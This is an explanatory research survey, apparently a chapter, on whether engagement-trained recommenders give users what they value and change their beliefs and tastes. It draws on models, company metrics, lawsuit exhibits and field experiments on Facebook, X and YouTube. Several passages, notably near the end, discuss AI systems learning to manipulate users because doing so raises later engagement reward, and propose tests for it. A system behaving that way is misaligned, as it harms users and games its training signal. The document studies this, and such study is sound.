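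When the recommender was built only for engagement, most simulated users who faced mainly addictive content became addicted. Adding the second part reduced addiction, but many users eventually left the platform altogether. The results were steadier when the engagement part learned more slowly, and steadier still when both parts learned from every interaction. More users then alternated between short visits and other activities.

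A company might accept such a design more readily than one that drives people away. But the researchers decided in advance which states were healthy and which were harmful, and rewarded the second part for keeping users out of long sessions. On a real platform, a long session may be a lapse or a film the user had looked forward to all week, and its length alone does not show which.

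## Do deployed recommenders maximise what their users value?

A company that trains its feed to lengthen sessions assumes that people stay longer when they get more out of it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how this assumption can fail even when the company cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the feed to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato crisps and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping somebody would take them away.

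### When more time means less benefit

In their model, an impulsive self and a thoughtful self share control of the user. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the user watches another without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. The thoughtful self also decides whether to open the app. Only the thoughtful self's benefit counts as the user's benefit.

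Take a user who opens a video app in the evening. Four numbers describe her session:

- *v* is the average value to her of a video while she still wants to watch.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that she still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a video triggers the impulse to watch another, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

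She wants to watch 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that she has had enough, but impulse keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average. Each of these gives her nothing and costs her *W*. Adding the two parts gives

expected session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app. With invented values of *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, she wants five videos and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens if the company changes only how moreish the videos are.

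| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions get steadily longer while the benefit shrinks, until the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

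A longer session can also leave her better off. If the company instead found videos that held her real interest for longer, raising *q* to 0.875 with no moreishness, she would again watch eight videos, but her net benefit would be 8 instead of 2. Someone who sees only the session length can't tell these cases apart. Moreish videos may also be more enjoyable. If *v* rose by 0.8 times *p*, her benefit would rise from 5 to 6 as *p* went from 0 to 0.5, then fall back to 5 at *p* = 0.75. Her sessions would keep getting longer throughout.

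The model simplifies a lot by assuming that the user's tastes never change and that she correctly predicts how a visit will go before she opens the app. It also assumes that her thoughtful self's preferences are the ones that count, which a defender of light entertainment might dispute.

Quitting is the only signal in this model that responds to the user's benefit, and the Netflix engineer who commented on Vendrov and Nixon's post relied on something similar. Netflix earns money from subscriptions and gains nothing directly from extra viewing, so the engineer argued that it ought to be aligned with what people want, unless people misjudge their own spending. A feed that sells advertising, by contrast, earns more from longer sessions. But subscriptions are a weak guarantee of alignment. If the user in the table paid a fee worth 0.5 per session, she would keep her subscription as her benefit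 fell from 5 to 1. A company can learn from cancellations that some people's benefit has dropped below the price, but it learns much less about everybody else.

### YouTube changes its target

YouTube has changed its recommender's target more than once because the old one proved misleading. When Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, the team cared most about video views, and its engineers trained the recommender to maximise clicks. Views rose sharply, but according to Business Insider, the team then noticed that people were switching quickly from one video to the next, partly because the recommendations were a poor match.

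In 2012 YouTube switched its target to watch time, first for suggested videos and later for search. It announced the result of its search experiments as "less clicking, more watching". A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the aim was to reduce deceptive clickbait. The experiments showed only that viewers' behaviour moved towards the new target, which would have happened whether or not they were better off.

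Some video makers also responded to the new measure by shortening their videos so that a larger share of viewers would reach the end. YouTube told them this wouldn't help, because the system rewarded a video for contributing to a longer viewing session. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, session length can rise while the user's benefit falls.

YouTube's engineers have interpreted the same behaviour in different ways. In 2011 they took rapid hopping between videos as a sign of frustration, whereas Chen and colleagues later took a rise in the number of videos watched as a sign of enjoyment. Both interpretations may be right, but the logs are not enough to tell.

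By 2019 YouTube was working on a measure called "quality watch time". Fortune reported that YouTube had not yet decided how the measure would work, although it uses such metrics to set staff pay and build its software. Goodrow described a version of the idea in a 2021 post on YouTube's blog. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts time spent on videos rated four or five as valued watch time. Most viewers never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given.

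Only a small fraction of Netflix users rate anything, the Netflix engineer wrote, because each app is a tiny part of their day and they don't want to work at improving it. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah suggested three ways a recommender trained on people's considered judgements could go wrong. The company might collect too few judgements, so its model might score harmful content highly when that content was unlike anything in the training data. The people who answered might disapprove of mindless fun and spoil the service for those who wanted it. Or everyone might judge their own viewing too harshly, so the feed would become worthy and dull and people would leave.

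These cases were hypothetical, but a company can look for the first two problems by surveying a fresh sample of viewers and comparing their answers with the model's predictions. This would still miss people who refuse every survey, and a larger sample would not correct judgements that people would later revise.

### Facebook rewards interaction

Facebook's 2018 change had a more appealing aim than watch time. Adam Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would prioritise posts that sparked conversations and meaningful interactions between people. Documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 add another motive. In late 2017 users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how the company quickly settled on a new metric in response, "meaningful social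 interactions" (MSI), which awarded points for likes, comments and even replies to event invitations.

Facebook based the points partly on a survey that asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and Facebook used the answers to adjust how much each relationship counted. The answers are stated preferences, but about interactions in general, so someone may truthfully say that comments from friends mean a lot to them and still hate the argument under a particular post.

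From 2017, Facebook counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times as much as a like, a weighting that became notorious. Facebook reasoned that a reaction meant the post had made a greater emotional impression (Nieman Lab, 2021). On that scale, 13 angry faces (65 points) outweigh 60 likes. This is the same problem as with the parking complaint, except that here the company had chosen the weights for billions of people.

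A Facebook employee warned early on that the feed could end up with a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" and let in more spam and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

Publishers noticed the effect too. In 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in an email that The Wall Street Journal (2021) later described. A BuzzFeed post about things that white people are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. News videos reached few people, as did articles about animals or self-care, and Peretti blamed MSI. He had a commercial interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its traffic, but the 16,000 comments illustrate the metric's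 failure to distinguish quarrels from other conversations.

Facebook researchers were expressing doubts by April 2019. In an undated internal document, a Facebook team proposed removing "downstream share MSI", a model that gave posts credit for the sharing they were expected to set off, from the ranking of all content. Facebook had already removed it for posts that its software classed as civic or health-related, and the team cited proven effects on misinformation. But the software missed many civic posts in the countries that Facebook considered most at risk. The team planned to judge the wider change by its effects on misinformation and inflammatory posts, and also on growth measures, including MSI itself.

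Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri defended the metric in a report reproduced by Canal Meio, saying the company had tested several versions before launch and kept refining the formula in response to research and user feedback. The leaked documents don't refute this, but they show that a target chosen partly from surveys promoted posts its designers had not wanted, and that employees could identify one of the causes. They are weaker evidence of what ordinary users thought of their feeds, because most of the complaints came from staff and publishers.

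### What the lawsuits disclosed

Lawsuits over social media design have revealed documents about the companies' goals. In February 2026 Mark Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in a case brought by a 20-year-old known as K.G.M. Her lawyer produced a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of raising the time people spent by 12% in 2016. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) reports his reply that the company no longer has such goals. However, IBTimes UK reported that Instagram had an internal target of 40 minutes a day in 2023 and planned to reach 46 by 2026. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* describes a later trial in Oakland, where the states submitted a 2016 email that named "teen time spent" as Instagram's overall company goal.

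Managers who must raise the time users spend on a platform will tend to approve whichever version of the feed does so in an A/B test, even if the ranking software maximises a different number.

The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) published a selection of exhibits from the federal litigation, including Meta slides from 2019 about a study of teenagers. "Teens can't switch off from Instagram even if they want to", the staff wrote, adding that teenagers used the language of addiction to talk about the app. This resembles the case in Kleinberg and colleagues' model where someone keeps watching after they would rather stop. The slides don't separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of notifications, messages and having friends on the app. A campaign group also has reason to pick the most damaging pages.

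The courts have not resolved that question. The jury in K.G.M.'s case found Meta and Google liable and awarded $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in March. The judge added $567 million in August and ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, as ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports.

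The largest case ended without a verdict on 26 August, when Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states and territories. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but guaranteed $12 billion, with roughly $5 billion more depending on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Individuals and school districts can still sue.

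Two large groups of cases, each with more than 3,000 claims, were still open in November. Courts had picked a few to try first as a guide to the rest, but most of those settled before or during trial, including one against Snap on 2 November. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, Bansal (2026) quotes the law professor Gregory Dickinson, who thinks the companies have decent defences because it is hard to show that a specific feature harmed a particular person. Settlements leave those defences untested, so the exhibits are more useful than the outcomes for judging whether feeds rank what users value.

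### Asking users about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this by asking people about posts from their own feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users, who each installed a browser extension. The extension hid the page while it recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions and their own, said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, and answered questions about politics if it was political.

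Earlier research had found that angry posts get more engagement, but people might see angry posts simply because they follow angry accounts. Comparing each person's ranked feed with a chronological feed from the accounts they follow helps isolate the effect of the ranking. The researchers also preregistered their hypotheses.

The table gives the main differences between the two feeds, in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary within the chronological feed. Positive numbers mean the ranked feed scored higher.

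| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see more like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

As a rough guide, if ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the average ranked tweet above about 68% of the chronological ones, and a difference of 0.06 would put it above about 52%. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, though those feelings may not last. Readers also felt slightly happier, by 0.12. The researchers had predicted this, but they had not expected anger, sadness and anxiety to rise as well.

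Users liked the ranked feed a little more than the chronological one overall, but they liked its political content less. The overall gain is small, considering that the ranking system predicts ten kinds of engagement for each user and a chronological feed makes no attempt to choose. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the site. Together, these results are the clearest evidence from a large platform that what a ranking gets people to do differs from what they say they want.

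The evidence is limited because participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and because rating about twenty tweets in a row is quite different from scrolling. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts that the ranking first showed them. The audit covers Twitter in one month of 2023, before X adopted its present ranking model.

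Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that followed stated preferences. For each person, they scored the rated tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People also saw fewer tweets from political opponents overall.

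This makes it less certain that asking people would fix the problem. Participants may have sincerely wanted to hear less from their opponents, in which case the simulated feed served them well but may have been bad for public debate. The small pool of tweets may also explain the result. About half came from the engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil posts by opponents to choose from. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they reduced the hostility without showing people more from their own side. The simulation also used each person's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict nearly all of them.

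The Netflix engineer raised a harder case. People say they want uplifting documentaries but then watch crime shows. A company might give them the documentaries and find that more of them cancelled. The engineer didn't know whether that would mean they had never really wanted the service. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the thoughtful self decides whether to cancel, so the cancellations would count against the documentaries. But someone might also cancel because the new service no longer tempts them, and be happy to have more free time.

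People might avoid this problem by choosing their feed in advance, before they see a tempting post. Twitter already let users switch to a chronological feed, and Meta's settlement requires it to offer teenagers one. But the engineer also observed that user controls often fail because nobody uses them. If most teenagers leave the ranked feed on, that won't show that they prefer it, because they may never have opened the settings.

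## Do deployed recommenders change what people believe and want?

Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking showed people angrier and more hostile tweets than a chronological feed did, but they did not follow participants to see whether they changed. Researchers who do look for such changes may be testing any of three claims, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

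The most modest claim is that the posts people see in a feed affect what they feel, think or want afterwards. A bolder claim is that ranking by engagement pushes people in a particular direction, for instance towards hostility. In *Human Compatible*, Russell goes further and claims that the system learned to push its users because users who had changed clicked more.

Experimenters can show that a feed influences people by altering it in any way. They have to compare the company's own ranking with an alternative, usually a chronological feed, to show which way that ranking moves people. Showing that a system learned to influence people because training rewarded it for doing so also requires evidence about how the company trained it.

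### A displayed rating pulls the user's own

Many recommenders display a predicted rating, such as "we think you'd give this four stars". In three laboratory experiments, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether that number affects the rating a person then gives. They presented the results at a workshop in 2011 as *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* and published them in a journal in 2013 as *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*

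In one experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from one to five stars. Some saw a made-up prediction, presented as a recommender's, that they would give it 1.5 stars, and others saw one of 4.5 stars. People who saw the low prediction before watching gave the episode 2.78 stars on average, and those who saw the high one gave it 3.48, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. People who saw no prediction gave it 3.22.

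The gap was not significantly different when viewers saw the number only after the episode (2.88 against 3.43). By then it was too late to affect their enjoyment while watching, so Adomavicius and colleagues concluded that it probably influences people when they are deciding what rating to give. When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant, so people were not simply moving their ratings towards any number on the screen.

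The other two experiments altered a real recommender's predictions. In one, 197 people each watched a programme they had not seen before. After the researchers adjusted for the system's actual predictions, people shown a prediction raised by 1.5 stars rated the programme about half a star higher than people shown one lowered by 1.5 stars. Unaltered predictions had no detectable effect. In the other experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each star added to or subtracted from the prediction moved their ratings by about 0.35 stars on average.

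This is good evidence of influence on ratings, but much weaker evidence of influence on tastes. All the ratings came from one session, and nobody checked whether a viewer who had seen 4.5 stars was more eager to watch the next episode.

Even so, a pull on ratings alone matters, because recommenders are trained on ratings. Suppose someone would give a joke three stars and the system displays a prediction of four. With a pull of 0.35, the person gives it 3.35 stars, and the recorded error falls from 1 star to 0.65 even though the prediction is no better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner would call this steering. An engineer who looked only at the logs would think the recommender was more accurate than it is.

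### The Facebook emotion experiment

Hoang and Albanie et al. both cited a 2014 paper in which researchers at Facebook and Cornell altered the emotional tone of the News Feed. For one week, the researchers withheld some posts from the feeds of 689,003 people. According to *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook Bit by Bit, one group saw fewer posts containing positive words, another saw fewer containing negative words, and each had its own control group.

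People who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words and more negative ones in their own updates. Those who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The differences were very small, and Pew Research Center pointed out that even tiny differences pass the usual tests of significance in a sample this large.

The researchers also measured the wording of people's posts rather than asking them how they felt. Someone may hold back a cheerful update because friends seem gloomy, without feeling any gloomier. Because the researchers chose which posts to withhold, the experiment shows that a feed can slightly affect what people write, but not in which direction Facebook's ordinary ranking was influencing them. Facebook treated acceptance of its data policy as consent, which led to a dispute over research ethics. The field experiments described below all recruited volunteers.

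### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and academics ran several much longer experiments together. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some users from the ordinary ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. The three-month experiment covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The moved users spent much less time on both platforms, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, polarisation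 over issues or affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party.

The same project tested the idea of an echo chamber. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports on 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, half of them saw fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Such sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group.

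Nyhan and colleagues had named eight political attitudes in advance, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, and none changed measurably. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight. If attitudes followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle past about 5% of other people. Another experiment, which removed reshared posts, also left political attitudes unchanged, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

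These null results are precise, but Meta altered the feed that served as the control in the comparison with a chronological feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. According to Courthouse News, the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

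Using separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during the period when the emergency changes could have had an effect. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had applied throughout the experiment and caused the whole 24% drop, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed (59.1 / 0.76 ≈ 78). This estimate is crude, because the two groups measured untrustworthiness differently and the drop began only after election day, well into the experiment. It suggests that the emergency changes explain a large part of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

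The criticism mainly concerns what people saw. It also weakens the finding about attitudes somewhat, because the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually careful version of Facebook's ranking. People on the normal version might have differed more from those on the chronological feed, but nobody can check that now. This problem affects the echo chamber experiment less, since both of its groups had a ranked feed and the emergency changes would have reached both.

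### Switching X's algorithm on

Nearly everyone in the Meta experiments had used a ranked feed for years. If the feed had already changed their views in a lasting way, removing it would show no effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological one.

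The experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the chronological or the ranked feed and paid them to stay on it. Of these users, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the ranked feed. Some in each group switched, so the researchers could study the effects of switching in both directions. The table shows how many people in each group gave a particular answer or followed a conservative account at the end of the experiment.

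| | Chronological before, stayed | Chronological before, switched to ranked | Ranked before, stayed | Ranked before, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans emphasise | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
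| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched to the ranked feed moved to the right on all these measures. On an index combining the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). People who left the ranked feed did not move back. Their estimated shift was 0.02, and the estimate was precise enough to make a reversal of the same size very unlikely. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

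Gauthier and colleagues also recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen on each feed. The ranked feed contained somewhat more conservative posts, many more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news organisations. Its posts averaged nearly five times as many likes.

The researchers think the shift lasts because people keep following accounts they found in the ranked feed. Someone who follows a conservative activist there will still see the activist's posts after switching to the chronological feed. The data support this explanation, since the chronological feeds of people whom the experiment had moved to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

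However, the researchers did not randomise which feed people had used beforehand. Those on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older and more often college graduates. The results held after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the surveys did not measure. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, though the sample was too small to establish this.

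Of all the experiments on people, this one gives the best evidence that a company's own ranking pushed its users in a particular direction. It is less clear that engagement caused the push. Activists' posts may have ranked highly because people reacted to them, or because of some other choice by the company. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. They also cite research that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

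### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed differs from a ranked one in dozens of ways. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only participants' exposure to hostile political posts. Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight traits, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these traits counted as hostile.

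The experiment ran during the 2024 election campaign with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three days of ordinary use, the extension altered the treated participants' feeds for a week. In one group of 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of about half the participants, which cut the number they saw by 91%. In the other group of 529, it added hostile posts that matched the treated users' own politics, which raised the number they saw by 23%.

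Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The table gives the difference between treated and control participants, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, asked within the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Warmth, asked after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
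| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the 2025 *Science* version, reports a two-point shift in warmth. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. The comparison slightly overstates the result, because the national trend has lasted, while the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. The intervals also include effects close to zero and effects twice as large as the one reported. The changes in anger and sadness appeared only in questions asked within the feed, so they were probably brief.

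The researchers chose which posts to move, so the result shows that ranking can influence people but not what X's own ranking does. Gauthier and colleagues tested engagement ranking itself on X and found no effect on affective polarisation. The reranking experiment and the audit by Milli and colleagues together suggest there would be an effect, since engagement ranking should make people colder towards opponents if it shows them more hostile posts and those posts make them colder. The ranking may add too few hostile posts to matter, or the coldness may fade between visits.

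### YouTube and artificial accounts

Political fears about recommenders often concern YouTube, where successive suggestions might lead a viewer from a mild video to an extreme one. According to Gauthier and colleagues, earlier research on YouTube's algorithm found little evidence of filter bubbles.

Some researchers investigate such fears with artificial accounts. A program logs in as a new user, follows a script, such as watching only conservative news, and records what the site recommends next. Because the program follows its script regardless of the recommendations, researchers can run two accounts that differ in only one way and attribute any difference in the recommendations to it. With real viewers, they could not easily tell whether the recommender led someone to extreme videos or the person went looking for them.

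But an artificial account has no opinions or tastes to change. If one that follows every suggestion ends up among extreme videos, this shows that the recommender tends to suggest such videos to viewers with that viewing history. It doesn't show that many people would follow the same suggestions, or that those who did would come to believe what they watched. For the same reason, an audit that finds no path to extreme videos can't rule out that YouTube changes its viewers in some other way, such as by giving them a taste for shorter videos.

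### Why the findings differ

The positive and negative results conflict less than they seem to. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on political attitudes of 0.12 standard deviations, which is about the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out. The effects in dispute are all fairly small, so differences in study design can easily determine whether researchers detect one.

One such difference is how much of the feed the treatment changed. In the echo chamber experiment, the average user saw 143 like-minded posts a day in the control group and 92 in the treatment group. Politics made up about 7% of a typical Facebook user's feed, so the treatment removed perhaps three or four like-minded political posts a day. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose X feeds contained a fair amount of politics, and their treatment removed about 15 hostile posts a day from the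 average participant's feed. Among experiments that instead gave people more posts from the other side, polarisation fell in one and rose in another.

Some attitudes are also easier to change than others. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views on current events, such as the war in Ukraine, but not in party loyalty, which many people had long before they joined X. The Meta experiments ran from about six weeks before the 2020 election to seven weeks after it, and Nyhan and colleagues suggest that opinions may be especially hard to change around a contentious presidential election.

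Three months is also short compared with a decade of daily use. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't measure effects that built up before it began. They compared newer and long-time Facebook users and found no sign that the results differed. If the feed had changed people mostly in their first few years, the newer users might have responded more. But by 2020 few American adults were new to social media, and a person who had just joined Facebook may have already spent years on Instagram.

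A harder problem is that all the field experiments randomised individuals. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020, so the 23,377 people in the echo chamber experiment were about one in 10,000 users. Their friends kept the ordinary feed and went on posting as before. If Facebook had changed everyone's feed, people would also have seen posts by friends whose feeds had changed.

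*Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found this kind of spillover in data from millions of Facebook users. Rain changed the mood of people's posts, and also the mood of posts by their friends in cities where it was dry. As an invented example, suppose a new ranking directly lowers each user's hostility by 1 point, and each user also picks up 30% of any change in their friends' hostility. An experiment on scattered individuals would find a drop of 1 point, but changing the ranking for everyone would eventually produce a drop of 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 points.

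The supply of posts would also change, which could strengthen or weaken the effect of the ranking. BuzzFeed's complaint to Facebook suggests that publishers closely watch which of their articles a ranking promotes. If every feed pushed hostile posts down, some publishers might write fewer of them, while others might learn to express the same hostility in words the language model wouldn't detect. An experiment on a few thousand people is too small to give publishers a reason to do either.

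The supply of posts also limits how much a new ranking can change a feed in an experiment. When Facebook showed people fewer like-minded posts, posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed. Most of the replacements came from sources with no clear leaning, because people follow few accounts that disagree with them. Experiments that switch off social media altogether avoid this limit, and they have found some political effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced polarisation. But leaving Facebook removes everything on it, including messages from friends, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of ranking.

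### Opinions and tastes

The recommender models of Krueger, Carroll and others are mostly about what users want to see, while the field experiments mostly measured political opinions. If a feed shifted someone's preference from long articles to short clips without changing their views on immigration, none of the surveys would have detected it.

Two results from the echo chamber experiment come closer to measuring tastes. People who saw fewer like-minded posts became more likely to react to or comment on the ones they did see, and slightly less likely to engage with each post from the other side, although they saw more of these. The first result gives no sign that three months with fewer like-minded posts weakened people's interest in them, although one might expect that from the model by Jiang and colleagues, in which interest grows with repeated clicks. However, the experiment also changed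 which posts people saw. The like-minded posts that survived the demotion were probably the ones that Facebook ranked as most appealing, which would raise the rate of engagement even if nobody's tastes had changed.

The other result is that more people followed conservative accounts on X. Following an account is a choice about what to see in future, so it is a better sign of taste than a survey answer. But people can't follow an account they have never come across. Some of those who followed an activist might have done so a year earlier if they had seen the account, in which case the ranked feed revealed a taste they already had.

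A researcher could separate discovery from a change in taste by showing everyone the same randomly chosen batch of posts at the start of an experiment and a second shared random batch at the end. Suppose two groups each engage with 4% of the political posts in the first batch, then spend three months on different feeds. If one group engages with 4% of the political posts in the second batch and the other with 6%, the difference would have to come from the people, since both groups saw the same posts.

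### Did any system learn to influence people because it paid?

None of these experiments tests whether a recommender learned to change its users to increase later engagement, and nobody appears to have published one that does. In most of them, the researchers decided what to change in the feed. The studies by Guess and colleagues and by Gauthier and colleagues instead compared people with and without a company's own ranking, but the researchers could not vary how the company had trained it.

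People who switched to X's ranked feed changed their views and also used X more. A system that had learned to influence people could produce this pattern, but so would a myopic system that showed people activists' posts because they get reactions today. To support the claim about learning, a study would need to show that people used X more because their views had changed, and that the system had picked posts for that reason.

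Piccardi and colleagues' experiment counts slightly against the idea that X has much to gain from making its users hostile. The treatment made people more hostile but had no significant effect on how often they visited X, how long they stayed or how often they reshared posts. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than other political posts. The experiment can't settle the question, since the treatment lasted only a week and a sample of 1,256 people is too small to detect gains as small as those Kuaishou reported for OneRec.

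A proper test would have to vary whether influencing users increases a recommender's reward. A platform could train two recommenders on the same data, with the same software and the same horizon of several months. One would receive reward for everything users did in that time, while the other would receive a corrected reward, like that of Farquhar and colleagues, which gives no credit for changing users' interests. The platform would then run each recommender on a different set of users for longer than the horizon. Ideally, it would assign whole groups of friends together to capture users' effects on one another.

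If the ordinary recommender had learned to influence people, it should give up some early clicks that its twin does not, like the policy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. People who see those early posts should later respond differently to the same randomly chosen posts, and that change should add more engagement than the recommender gave up. If users of both recommenders changed by the same amount, the change would be a side effect. If the ordinary recommender changed people more without giving up any clicks, the result would be harder to interpret, because a post can be popular today and also change people in ways that increase their later engagement.

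The weak point of such a test is the twin's reward. It relies on a model of users, and an error in that model could make the two recommenders differ for reasons unrelated to influence. A myopic recommender would be a simpler comparison, but it would also differ from the ordinary one in other ways, such as how much clickbait it showed.

Companies that use A/B tests to choose between versions of a feed would need a different check, because the selection may happen outside the software. They could use their records to see whether the versions that won long tests had changed users more than the losing versions that did equally well on the first day. This would be cheaper than training new recommenders, if the company had measured users' tastes as well as their clicks.

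Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to change the order of posts on X without the company's permission, but outside researchers would need the company's help to retrain the recommender or read the records of past tests.

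## Which ideas passed from recommender research to language models?

Several researchers who had modelled manipulative feeds went on to study language models. They brought the concern that a system trained on people's reactions may learn to influence them. The remedies they had designed for recommenders have been used much less. The main method of training chatbots on human judgements arose separately, as did other ideas that look borrowed.

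### Who worked on both

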